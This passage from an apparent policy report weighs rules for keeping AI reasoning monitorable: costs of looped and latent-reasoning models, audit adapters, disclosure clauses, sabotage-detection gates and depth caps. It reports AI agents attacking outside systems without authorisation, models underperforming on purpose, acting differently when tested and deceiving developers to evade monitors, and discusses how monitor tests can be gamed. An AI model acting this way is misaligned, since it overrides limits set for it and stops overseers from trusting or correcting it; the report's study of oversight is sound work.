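The formula measures how well a model predicts text, which can differ from how well it reasons. In a comparison that Le and colleagues describe, a model that ran 12 layers twice scored 34.3 on maths problems, against 29.3 for a model with 24 different layers, though the looped model predicted text less well (a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40). That five-point gain was unusual, as other ways of reaching 24 layers by looping changed the maths score by −0.9, +0.5 and −4.5 points.

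*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that looped models can outperform ordinary ones at equal compute. The paper compares Loopie, which has 20 billion weights and runs each of its 27 layers twice, with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights and 48 layers. Loopie's average score on eight benchmarks was lower at first, but it passed the larger model's after about 600 billion tokens of training and stayed higher.

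The two models took equally long to train, although Loopie needed about 1.4 times as many operations. Storing fewer layers freed memory, so each chip could process twice as much text at a time and run more efficiently. Schwethelm and colleagues count operations rather than training time, which partly explains their less favourable conclusion. Developers pay for time on chips, so training time is closer to the actual cost, though the efficiency gain depends on the hardware and software.

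Loopie performs 54 layer operations per token, an eighth more than the ordinary model's 48. A ban on all looping would forbid Loopie even though it adds little depth, while a limit on depth could allow it.

### Where a ban could cost more

The designs that threaten oversight most use many more loops, and the extra loops have so far brought diminishing returns. Le and colleagues report that Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights, scored 58.5% on HellaSwag with 8 loops, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32. In a separate speed test, going from 16 to 32 loops cut its output from 380 tokens a second to 201. Marchenko and colleagues found that loops five to eight barely improved a model's predictions. On current evidence, a rule that allowed only a few loops would sacrifice little performance, but more loops may help with harder problems. The survey also describes a model that used extra loops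 to solve some problems that required more reasoning steps than any in its training.

A ban on looping of any kind would hurt small models on phones, which have little memory. For example, a model with 125 million weights improved from 46.3% to 47.0% on common-sense tests when each of its 30 layers was run twice. On an iPhone 13, the looped model took 16.0 milliseconds, compared with 15.6 without looping and 29.0 for a model with 60 separate layers. Regulators are unlikely to be worried about such small models.

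Looping may also help when training data is scarce. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a looped model with 97 million weights scored 76.16 on BLiMP, a test of grammar. That was 5.36 points higher than an ordinary 48-layer model with about 350 million weights, which used the same amount of computation per answer. Much of that gap arose because the 48-layer model did badly. The shallowest ordinary model in the comparison scored 75.21, less than a point below the looped model.

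The potential gains from long latent reasoning are much harder to estimate. The survey describes a model that reasons this way, LLoCoT, which took 11.5 seconds on 128 coding prompts, compared with 15.2 seconds for a model that wrote out its reasoning. But LLoCoT used nearly twice as much memory, and the two models' answers may have differed in length and quality. If the time difference held in a large service, a ban would increase computing time by about a third.

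A theoretical result suggests a larger potential gain. A looped transformer can reproduce the result of any number of written reasoning steps in the same number of loops. But the looped model in the proof also has extra token positions, a wider residual stream and more attention heads, so the proof doesn't show that loops alone are enough.

All of these models are far smaller than frontier models. Small gains may vanish at larger scale, or developers may learn to use loops that are now wasted. OpenAI's reported use of looping in Astra suggests that the company found it worthwhile, but OpenAI has not published a comparison showing how much looping improved performance.

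### The price of legibility

A developer can also make a model easier to oversee without changing its architecture. In December 2025, OpenAI trained models of different sizes and compared them at several levels of reasoning effort. It found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing per answer and is slightly less capable, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". However, OpenAI trained each model only once and did not account for how long users would have to wait.

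The term has other meanings. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, uses it for the gains a developer gives up by avoiding heavy training on the chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its intentions. IAPS uses it for the overall cost to a developer of keeping a model monitorable, relative to the benefits to society. Estimates of the tax are comparable only if they use the same definition.

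Some researchers go further and build architectures that are easier to interpret. This is more burdensome than keeping hook points, because it restricts what the model can learn. *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, from March 2026, splits the residual stream in two and limits how attention heads can mix information. The paper measures the effect on performance using validation loss, the average of −log(*p*) over text the model did not train on, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The last column converts this to perplexity.

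| How heads can mix information | Rise in loss | Approximate rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads exchange information through one number per pair | 2.5% | 6% |
| Attention heads stay separate | 3.3% | 8% |
| Attention heads and feed-forward channels stay separate | 7.9% | 21% |

The baseline for these figures already splits the residual stream, which raised loss by about 3% in a separate test. If the increases compound, the most interpretable version has a loss about 11% above an ordinary transformer's, and the version with the smallest increase has a loss about 6% above it.

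In return, the heads became more specialised. In a model with separate attention heads, one head matched a pronoun to the right person or thing 48.3% of the time, compared with 25–30% for heads in the ordinary design. The models had fewer than 30 million weights and learned from school texts on a single graphics card. The paper warns that the penalty may grow with more varied text, and that school texts probably made clear structure easier to learn.

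OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are far more expensive. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, leaving as few as one in 1,000 nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a researcher can trace what it does. They tested the models on 20 simple Python coding tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. On average, the circuits for these tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

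Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. The researchers expect better software and training methods to reduce this, but they do not think the method will ever be efficient enough for frontier models. They propose using small sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. The extra computing rules out sparse weights as a general requirement, even if they are scientifically valuable.

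Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, gives a reason full legibility might always be expensive. Ordinary models appear to represent many more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with others. If every direction had to have one clear meaning, a stream of 8,192 numbers could represent only 8,192 concepts. Yang proposes requiring readable values at only a few checkpoints, but does not measure what this would cost.

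The penalty is sometimes smaller. Gao, Meng and colleagues conclude from their survey that some interpretable designs remain competitive, and the mixture-of-experts model MoE-X, described earlier, beat GPT-2 at predicting text. But these results come mostly from small models. A rule that only preserves interfaces would not require any of these designs.

### Writing and maintaining adapters

Suppose a developer introduces ten architectures a year. For each one, an engineer spends eight days writing an adapter, two days checking it, and ten days repairing it as the surrounding software changes. The total is 200 working days, or about one full-time job. If that job costs $500,000 a year, it equals 1% of the $50 million computing cost in the earlier example.

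These numbers are guesses, but even ten times the work would cost a large developer much less than running the audit copy. A university group that releases an experimental model would do the same work for each architecture without the revenue to pay for it.

Looped models show why some adapters take longer to write. An address such as `blocks.5.hook_out` refers to one activation per token in an ordinary model, but to four in a model that runs its layers four times, so the adapter must record the loop as well as the layer. The order of the loops also varies between designs. Loopie runs layer 1 twice before layer 2, while most earlier looped models run the whole stack before repeating it.

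Some looped models also let tokens stop early. If a token stops after two loops, an auditor has no activation to patch for it at loop four. In Huginn, later tokens can still use the stopped token's keys and values from the second loop, while Mixture-of-Recursions excludes the token from attention in any loop it did not reach.

AI coding agents should be good at writing adapters because software can check much of the result. An agent can run checks like nnterp's, compare the wrapped model's output with the original's, and keep revising until everything passes. If agents did all the writing and half the repairs in the example, the engineer's work would fall from 200 days to 70.

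Checking what each hook means is harder to automate. An adapter can pass every shape test and still mislead an auditor, as the attention hook with two meanings and the Gated DeltaNet table showed earlier. Unfamiliar designs will probably need human reviewers the longest, because agents have fewer examples to copy.

Custom serving software is likely to cost more than adapters. A developer that writes its own fused kernels would have to build live hooks into them and retest them after each change. Requiring only a few live hooks would avoid most of this work.

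### Exposing secrets

Reporting only the total opaque serial depth would reveal little about a model's architecture. Under the formula given earlier, a depth of 10,320 could come from a model with 120 layers or one with 60 layers that run twice. Redwood Research acknowledges that its reporting proposal would involve sharing some intellectual property, but argues that outside verifiers would not need to see the architecture because they could interview employees. The proposal would also give employees a way to alert the verifiers to false statements.

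Results from monitorability tests reveal even less about the design. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* judges four indicators reasonably feasible to disclose, two on the quality of the reasoning text and two on how well monitors work. The paper's audit found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each disclosed only some of them.

An adapter is more sensitive because it lists the model's components, their order and often their sizes. This information is already public for open models, but publishing a closed model's adapter could reveal much of its architecture to rivals. The developer therefore has a good reason to show it only to auditors bound by confidentiality.

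A rival could use a model's activations to train an imitation of it. In the earlier example, the residual stream at one layer held about 7,700 times as many bits as a written token. Much of that may be useless for copying the model, but a large export would give a rival far more to learn from than the text alone. Auditors can reduce the risk by running their tools on the developer's computers and taking only the results with them.

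Permission to change activations is riskier than permission to read them. An auditor who can add a vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests can also subtract it. Someone who learns which activations a misuse detector reads may be able to design prompts that evade the detector. An audit copy also puts the model's weights in another place that needs protection, though this adds little risk if the copy runs in the same secure facility as the original.

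A developer may exaggerate the value of its secrets to avoid scrutiny, but it may also underinvest in security because others would bear much of the harm if its model were stolen. Confidentiality is therefore a reason to control auditors' access carefully, but only sometimes a reason to refuse it.

### How the total varies by design

The table lists estimated costs for several possible rules. The computing figures are based on the same audit copy as before and exclude the cost of checking compliance.

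| Rule | Computing | Capability given up | Engineering | Risk to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover values that fused kernels discard | 5% for rerunning 1% of traffic | None | Adapter and audit copy | Low if the copy stays with the developer |
| Allow live monitoring of the residual stream | About 2% in the OrigaMI tests | None | Hooks in serving software | Moderate; higher if outsiders can change activations |
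| Report opaque serial depth | Negligible | None | One calculation per design | Low |
| Limit depth but allow a few loops | Little or none | Probably small today | Little, if developers know the limit before training | Low |
| Ban long latent reasoning | Perhaps a third more, from one small test | Unknown, possibly large | Large for developers that already use it | Low |
| Require weight-sparse models | 100 to 1,000 times as much | Frontier capability, in practice | New training and serving software | Low |

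A developer can keep its fused kernels and recover the values they discard by rerunning traffic. The cost is fairly predictable and falls if the developer reruns less. A ban on latent reasoning offers no similar compromise. If latent reasoning eventually let models solve problems that written reasoning could not, the ban would prevent every product or discovery that depended on it. Averaging across these rules would overstate the cost of recovering discarded values and understate the cost of the ban.

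Redwood points out that a company spends less if it stops developing an architecture that is too hard to monitor early in research. Once the company has trained a frontier model with that architecture and built its serving software around it, it might have to train a replacement to comply with a ban.

### If rivals do not hold back

Even a small cost may be hard for one developer to accept alone. Suppose two developers each earn 100. If only one adopts latent reasoning, it earns 120 and the other earns 80. If both adopt it, each earns 100 again, but their models are harder to oversee. Whatever its rival does, each developer earns 20 more by adopting latent reasoning, so both adopt it even if they would prefer that neither did.

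If a common rule forbids latent reasoning for both developers, each earns 100 and neither has to fear that the other will switch. They still give up any real improvement the design would have brought, but they don't lose customers to each other.

The rule offers no such protection against a developer it does not bind, such as one in another country. If that developer adopts latent reasoning, it could take customers from both of the others, and those customers would then be using models with less oversight than before. The strength of this objection depends on how much of an advantage latent reasoning gives and how many serious competitors the rule leaves out. IAPS argues that the size of the monitorability tax determines whether voluntary agreements are enough or whether domestic policy or international agreements are needed.

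Voluntary norms are weakest when keeping a model auditable means giving up a lot of performance. The Frontier Model Forum prefers architectures that need a chain of thought and advises against training reasoning text to "look nice", but both only "all else equal". A developer that expects a large gain from latent reasoning can say that this condition isn't met. Good intentions may not be enough either, since a co-author of the 2025 position paper on monitorability was OpenAI's chief scientist when the company built Astra.

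There is some pressure in the other direction, because customers who value oversight may avoid models with hidden reasoning. News of Astra's hidden reasoning soon reached general readers through articles such as *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026). But this pressure did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra.

A developer that avoids looping currently seems to face only a modest competitive disadvantage. Larger ordinary models can match most of the measured gains with a similar amount of computing, although they need more memory. A developer that waits can also catch up later with fairly little computing. Marchenko and colleagues converted an existing Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights into a looped one using less than 1% of the computing that went into its original training. The converted model improved on most benchmarks, though an ordinary model with 4 billion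 weights was still stronger with similar computing per answer. It is unknown whether a frontier model could be converted with a similarly small share of its training computing, and a switch to long latent reasoning could require much more training.

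## Choosing the form of the requirement

A requirement can oblige developers to provide information, through regular reports or a published policy. It can also oblige them to keep a working audit copy, or to show that a monitor catches their model when it misbehaves. The most restrictive forms limit what developers may train, by capping opaque serial depth or listing forbidden designs.

Whatever form the requirement takes, the drafter has to define which models it covers. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it excludes equally capable models trained with less computing. Redwood Research instead proposes covering every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. A rule limited to released products would not have covered the internal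 evaluation from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The sample clauses below use Redwood's definition and call these models "covered".

### Reporting the design and the test results

> Every six months, a developer must report the opaque serial depth of its covered models as a multiple of a named open model's, state whether its models exchange vectors with one another, and publish its results on monitorability tests.

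Under this clause, outsiders would have learned how much deeper Astra was than its predecessor. Redwood asks companies to disclose much the same information, along with the rough distribution of depths across all their covered models, so that a company cannot present one shallow model as typical. It also suggests comparing how much a new design improves a model's abilities without written reasoning to how much it improves the model's abilities overall. Suppose past models gained one point without written reasoning for every two points overall. If a new design adds four points without written reasoning but only two overall, it has added far more hidden reasoning than past progress would explain.

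In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman propose five indicators chosen from 21 candidates. The first supports the other four, because outsiders cannot check scores on reasoning text they have not seen.

| Indicator | What the developer would provide | What a bad result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning text and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | The model no longer needs to write in order to reason |
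| Naturalness | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 | The text is drifting away from human language |
| Faithfulness | Scores on several tests of whether the text matches the computation | The text could mislead a monitor |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviours that escape the monitoring system | The monitor is too weak or too easy to fool |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | Reading the reasoning adds little |

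A model's written reasoning can fail to match its computation in different ways, so checking faithfulness takes several tests. One test is to reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact words may have carried information that a reader cannot see.

Davies and Bearman compared these indicators with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three developers earned full marks for uplift and partial marks for the other four indicators. Davies and Bearman conclude that the whole set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator. But the reports on those four are incomplete, so the evidence of feasibility is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

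A developer could obey the clause and still hide a problem by reporting only an average. If 95% of a model's chains of thought score 4 for legibility and 5% score 0, the mean is 3.8 even though one in 20 is unreadable. Davies and Bearman leave the choice of test to developers, partly to make gaming harder, but this also lets a developer pick the test on which its model scores best. A drafter could require developers to report their worst results alongside the average and to run one common test in addition to their own.

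Reporting also doesn't stop developers from using architectures that are hard to audit, and Davies and Bearman take OpenAI's release of Astra as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough. Korbak still sees a strong case for starting with reporting. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, he says most policy interventions in this area involve complex trade-offs, while measuring monitorability and using the results looks good in every respect.

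Disclosure can go much further than this. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses *Plan A*, an AI Futures Project proposal for an arms-control deal between the United States and China. Each side would see all of the other's AI research, including architecture designs, and could run any experiment the other's researchers could run. If one side disliked a design, the two would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. This would give regulators nearly everything they need to judge an architecture, but it would require a loss of secrecy that no company has offered to accept.

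### Publishing a policy

> Before training a covered model, a developer must publish a policy that sets out which designs the developer considers a threat to readable reasoning, what evidence it would need before using one, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The developer must follow this policy and publish every change to it.

Redwood proposes these three elements and also asks companies to reveal roughly how much of their research computing and staff they devote to such designs. That figure could give an early warning, because a company may work on a new architecture for a long time before training a large model with it.

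With a policy clause, the regulator only has to decide whether the developer followed its own policy, not which architectures are safe. But the developer writes that policy. A commitment to "consider monitorability alongside other factors" permits any architecture, and a developer with a stricter policy could amend it the day before training begins. A 90-day notice period for amendments would at least give employees, customers and officials time to object.

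Two proposals for voluntary measures are close to this form. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* suggests that developers consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacks monitorable reasoning and, if they deploy the model, document the decision in its system card. The Frontier Model Forum wants monitorability scores to help guide how developers choose algorithms, data and architectures, and it calls the harm to monitoring a "significant con" of latent reasoning.

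### Keeping an audit copy

> For two years after last using a covered model, a developer must keep a copy of it with the same weights and rounding rules, an adapter that exposes the values listed in the technical annex, and the tokens and software version of every conversation it has flagged or sampled.

An auditor could use this copy to recover what fused kernels, absorbed keys and skipped layers hide in normal service. It would also help investigators. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence the developer must keep. A duty to preserve an audit copy and the recorded tokens would fill part of that gap.

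The clause does nothing for readable reasoning, and the law would need a separate right of access to the copy.

A developer could most easily undermine the clause by flagging almost no conversations, since it would then have to keep almost no records. The annex could prevent this by setting a minimum random sample of conversations to keep. It should also require the save-and-reload test described earlier, to catch adapters that expose only duplicates.

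Only one of the published proposals, *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), makes hooks a central demand. It calls for built-in "audit hooks" that produce permanent logs linking each of a model's decisions to the circuits behind it. This goes further than the sample clause, which asks only for activations. Researchers cannot yet reliably trace large models' decisions to circuits, so a developer required to log these links would have to log guesses. The paper also warns of "explanation theater", in which a convincing story about a model's internals fails under scrutiny and gives auditors false confidence.

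### Passing a test

> A developer may not use a covered model, even internally, unless a monitor catches at least 95% of the model's attempts at the sabotage tasks in the annex while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of its honest work. Before the test, the developer must use the method in the annex to train the model to evade monitors.

The opening post in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes a gate like this, without the numbers. It would begin as a joint statement by companies or a transparency measure. The monitor could use any interpretability technique the company uses in practice, so a developer with good enough tools for reading vectors could choose latent reasoning.

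Unlike the other forms, a test covers every cause of lost monitorability, including better pretraining, rewards that teach a model to tidy up its reasoning, and extra loops. It also requires a fair number of sabotage attempts. A monitor that catches only 95% of sabotage would still catch 59 attempts in a row about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of sabotage therefore needs 59 attempts without a miss. Raising the standard to 99% increases that number to 299.

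The limit on false alarms is necessary because a monitor could otherwise catch all sabotage by flagging everything. Even with that limit, a developer could manipulate the result through how it prepares the model. Suppose each of ten reasonable ways of preparing the model has an independent 20% chance of wrongly letting it pass. A developer that tries all ten and reports the best result has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of passing. The annex would have to specify the preparation method in advance and require the developer to report every attempt.

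In Redwood's sketch of a stress test, the result depends heavily on the method. At the lowest level, evaluators only ask the model to do the side task without a monitor catching it. They can also optimise the prompt, fine-tune the model to be better at covert work, or train it heavily for that purpose. Redwood thinks some training is probably necessary, because a model could otherwise underperform on purpose, but too much training would overstate the model's ability to evade monitors. According to the gate proposal, training directly against the monitor would eventually be too severe, and elicitation should instead match the pressure to evade monitors that a model would realistically meet in training. Nobody has settled how to measure that pressure.

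Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that they often cannot tell whether training has merely taught a model to do well on alignment benchmarks. If a legislature wrote a pass mark into law today, nobody would yet know what a passing score meant.

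### Limiting depth

> A developer may not train a covered model with more than twice the opaque serial depth of the reference model. The calculation must follow the annex and include everything that runs between one readable output and the next, at the highest setting the developer uses.

A developer can check this clause against its plans before it buys any computing time. One participant in the neuralese discussion thinks architectures with unbounded serial depth are less likely to become a problem than illegible text, and puts the chance at perhaps 25%. But the participant considers a rule against them feasible and worthwhile, because they have a precise mathematical definition and could quickly become much more dangerous.

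The words "everything that runs" close a loophole. Without them, a developer could train a main model within the limit and give it a second model as a tool. The main model would send the tool a question in English, and the tool would reason through 1,000 latent steps and reply in English. Both messages would be readable, but most of the reasoning would have taken place in the tool's latent steps.

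Even a well-drafted limit has the gaps described earlier. For example, it doesn't cover the vectors that parallel agents exchange. The annex should also name a specific reference model and version. If it referred to "the deepest open model", a developer could raise the limit for everyone by publishing a very deep open model.

None of the proposals from Redwood, the Frontier Model Forum or Davies and Bearman contains a cap. Redwood treats depth as something to measure and explain.

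### Forbidding or requiring particular designs

> A developer may not train a covered model that passes continuous vectors from its last layer back to its first.

This clause is the easiest to understand but also the easiest to get wrong. A model could comply while passing vectors from its second-last layer back to its second, or while writing in invented symbols instead of continuous vectors. The clause would also forbid some looped models that are barely deeper than ordinary ones. Any list of named designs will miss some designs it should cover and forbid some it should allow.

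A drafter can soften such a ban by reversing the burden of proof. According to Davies and Bearman, Shah and Dragan's essay *The case for reasoning transparency* favours preserving transparent architectures through developer commitments or potential regulation, and would require developers to show that any departure from written reasoning does not reduce monitorability. The developer, who knows the design best, would have to produce the evidence, and the regulator would not need to predict every variation.

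Sengupta and colleagues instead list properties that a model should have, including separable modules, sparse connections, a limit on how many concepts one unit can represent, and a record of where each representation came from. They concede that these constraints trade off against raw capacity. A statute could not use the list as it stands because it sets no thresholds, so a model with two modules would count as modular just as one with 2,000 would.

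They also consider alternatives to legislation. Auditors, certification bodies, insurers and large customers could ask for these properties in contracts, and a buyer can insist on a demanding standard for a hospital system without imposing it on every developer. A government department could refuse to buy models that do not meet one of the lighter clauses. This only works while the buyer has a comparable alternative.

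### How far the proposals go

The table shows how much freedom each proposal would leave a developer that wanted to use latent reasoning.

| Proposal | Main demand | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| *Chain of Thought Monitorability* | Publish test results and consider them in decisions | Release the model and document the choice |
| Frontier Model Forum | Prefer designs that need written reasoning, all else equal | Decide that other benefits matter more |
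| Davies and Bearman | Report five indicators and give qualified outsiders access | Use any design, and publish the poor scores |
| Redwood Research | Report depth, run regular stress tests and publish a policy | Use any design its own policy permits |
| Gate in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* | Show that a monitor catches sabotage | Use any design that its monitors can handle |
| Shah and Dragan | Prove that a departure from written reasoning does no harm | Use the design once it has the proof |
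| Sengupta and colleagues | Build in modularity, sparsity and audit hooks | Use latent reasoning, if the vectors meet these aims |

In a 2025 paper, IAPS leaves the choice of mechanism open but recommends three steps that would be useful in any case. Developers should publish the results of monitorability evaluations, governments should prepare ways to verify compliance, and outside researchers should work on monitoring new architectures in case efforts to preserve the old ones fail.

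In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) base their case on accountability. They begin with a series of 2026 incidents in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acted against outside systems without authorisation, and argue that advances in capabilities "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". A legislature that adopted this principle could still choose any of the clauses above, but the lighter ones would let a developer openly violate the principle.

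### Design rules against outcome rules

A cap on depth and a sabotage test both aim to stop a developer from using a model that nobody can oversee. Disputes over the cap happen before training, when little is known about the model, while disputes over the test happen after the developer has already paid to train the model.

The case for testing outcomes starts from companies' risk reports, which explain why their models are safe to use. According to the gate's author, the most important argument in these reports is that models cannot yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without being caught by auditing or monitoring. Latent reasoning is bad mainly to the extent that it weakens this argument. If defenders of latent reasoning are right that interpretability can make up for the loss, they should be able to show it in a test. A developer whose model fails can improve its monitors or undo the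 change that caused the failure. Supporters and critics of chain-of-thought monitoring could therefore accept the same rule.

The main reply in the discussion is that undoing the change is far harder than it sounds, because the developer would have to pay for the training run twice. Staff who had worked on the model would have strong reasons to argue that the test was too harsh, or that a little extra training had fixed the problem. The same dispute would recur with every model, and the pressure would always be to release it.

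The reply also points out that tests cover only behaviours someone has thought to look for, so a good score on a list of sabotage tasks would overstate how well overseers understand a model that no longer writes down its reasoning.

Evidence against a design may also arrive slowly. Suppose two architectures can, without writing anything down, do tasks that take a person 20 minutes. That task length doubles every 12 months on the old design and every 8 months on the new one. After a year the lengths are 40 and 57 minutes, a gap that a company could attribute to better data. After three years they are 160 and 453 minutes. By then, the company's software, chips and research would all depend on the new design.

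The gate's author answers that critics will find it easier to stop a design once they have clear evidence of harm than beforehand on suspicion. This is a reasonable point about company politics. Astra only partly contradicts it, because OpenAI released the model despite evidence of lower monitorability but had not committed to act on such evidence. Another participant doubts that anyone can write consistent rules against "neuralese", and likes the gate because it would also restrain the gradual growth of silent reasoning in ordinary transformers. A more sceptical participant asks how companies can still rely on monitoring in their risk reports after it failed to catch several serious incidents.

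Design rules also have drawbacks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that firm commitments to protect written reasoning in its present form could block better safety methods, such as supervising the reasoning to improve a model's behaviour. A design ban could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities. If developers obeyed it for five years and then abandoned it together, they could apply five years' growth in computing power to the newly permitted designs at once, and capabilities might advance faster than overseers could adapt.

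A test can respond to the gradual decline in auditability that comes from training and general capability, while a cap could stop a switch to thousands of latent steps before anyone spent money on it. A drafter could combine the two by making the cap a trigger for extra scrutiny. Developers could train freely below the cap, but before going above it they would have to compare two small models that differ only in design, as suggested earlier for Astra, and show that monitors did about equally well on both.

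With this arrangement, most of the dispute takes place before developers have spent much on a design, and researchers have a way to prove a new design harmless. Its weakness is that it assumes the behaviour of small models predicts that of large ones. The participant who argued for an architecture commitment also favours adding a commitment on monitorability, partly because a rule on architecture would reduce the pressure on the tests.

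### What existing AI laws require

The European Union comes closest to regulating the information that a design rule would need. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document a model's architecture and number of parameters and give this to the AI Office on request. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, adds a report on each of the most capable models. Constantin identified this report as the official place for evidence about monitorability. The report includes a high-level description of the architecture but no measurement of depth.

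The Code mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure but does not require it. It also provides for independent evaluators to have access to a model's chains of thought "if available". Because of that qualifier, a developer whose model reasons in vectors, and so has no chain of thought, can satisfy the provision without providing anything.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, issue a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers can report such deception only if they notice it, and the law does not require them to keep the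 model's reasoning readable enough to do so.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, similarly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in July 2026 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

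None of these duties prescribes hook points, separate attention projections or a maximum depth. Another jurisdiction may have such a rule, and later standards could add one. The Illinois audits are a plausible place for it, because auditors may need an audit copy or raw reasoning to judge a developer's safety measures. European drafters could make a smaller change with a large effect by removing "if available" from the Code, or by requiring an explanation whenever a model has no chain of thought.

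### Telephone interception and car diagnostics

Governments have required inspection interfaces in complex technology before. In 1994, the United States passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) because new digital equipment was making it harder for police to tap telephones. The law required carriers to be able to isolate a customer's calls when a court authorised it, identify who was calling whom, and deliver both to the police without disrupting service.

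The law sets out these functions and forbids law-enforcement agencies from demanding a particular equipment design. A carrier that follows an accepted industry standard counts as compliant. This approach is close to the functional wording recommended earlier for AI models, and under it carriers could replace nearly all their technology while the duty stayed in force. But the FBI considered the first industry standard incomplete, and regulators and courts were still resolving the dispute over the missing features in 2002.

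Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to equipment that carriers had installed by the start of 1995. Carriers generally had to pay for changes to later equipment themselves. An AI rule would involve the same division between existing models, which were not built with an adapter in mind, and new ones, whose developers can plan for one.

CALEA did not keep communications readable. Carriers do not have to decrypt messages unless they supplied the encryption and hold the key, and many people now use apps with end-to-end encryption. The police can receive a perfect copy of such a message without being able to read it. A hook on a latent-reasoning model could fail in the same way if it gave an auditor an exact copy of every vector but the auditor could not interpret them.

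The interfaces also attracted intruders. In 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers activated the interception functions built into Vodafone's exchanges in Greece and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In November 2024, US agencies announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several American carriers and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders. An audit copy that lets outsiders read and change activations would need stronger protection than the exchanges had.

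Car diagnostics offer a more encouraging precedent. From the 1996 model year, US rules required new cars and light trucks to monitor their own emission controls. A car had to light a warning lamp when a fault could push emissions well above the legal limit, typically to 1.5 times that limit, and report standard fault codes through a standard connector. Any garage could then read a car's fault codes with the same inexpensive tool. Manufacturers paid for the sensors, software and certification, and could pass the cost on to buyers. They kept their own engine designs, much as AI developers could keep their own architectures if they supplied adapters.

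The system was good at detecting broken parts but poor at detecting deliberate deception. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The diagnostic port did not expose the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess by measuring emissions from cars driven on ordinary roads. An AI model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test poses a similar problem for any outcome rule, though it may do so without anyone having programmed it to.

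People also used the port to cheat. Some owners use it to reprogram their engines and disable the pollution controls, which is a reason to let most auditors read activations but not change them. When states began to accept a reading from the port in place of a tailpipe measurement, some inspectors plugged their reader into a car that would pass and recorded the result for a faulty one. A developer could similarly give auditors a copy that passes every test but is not the model its customers use.

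## Deciding who verifies compliance, and how

A developer that hands over an audit copy makes three claims: the promised interfaces exist, they report the values the model uses, and the copy is the same model that users get. An inspector can check the first two claims by testing the copy. Checking the third also requires evidence from the servers that answer users, which the developer usually controls.

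### A conformance test for an imagined model

Suppose a developer submits a hybrid mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Twelve layers use ordinary attention with 32 heads, and the other 36 use Gated DeltaNet. Every layer also has 256 experts and runs eight of them per token. The inspector picks a prompt of 1,000 tokens, keeps it secret until the test, and runs these checks:

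| Check | What the model must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Give the same next-token scores as the original software, within that software's own variation |
| Shapes | Return a stream of 1,000 × 4,096 after every layer, attention patterns of 32 × 1,000 × 1,000 in 12 layers, and router scores of 1,000 × 256 in all 48 |
| Sums | Return attention rows that sum to one and put no weight on later tokens |
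| Recalculation | Return weights and values that reproduce each head's output |
| Intervention | Change its output when the inspector overwrites a value, and keep it when the inspector writes the same value back |
| Earlier tokens | Keep every activation for the first 999 tokens when the inspector changes the last one |
| Positive control | Fail the relevant check when the inspector plants a fault on purpose |

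The agreement check matters because a wrapper can alter what a model computes. If the wrapped and original models use the same kernels, their scores should be identical. If the kernels differ, the inspector can run the original at several batch sizes, measure how much its scores vary, and accept differences up to that size.

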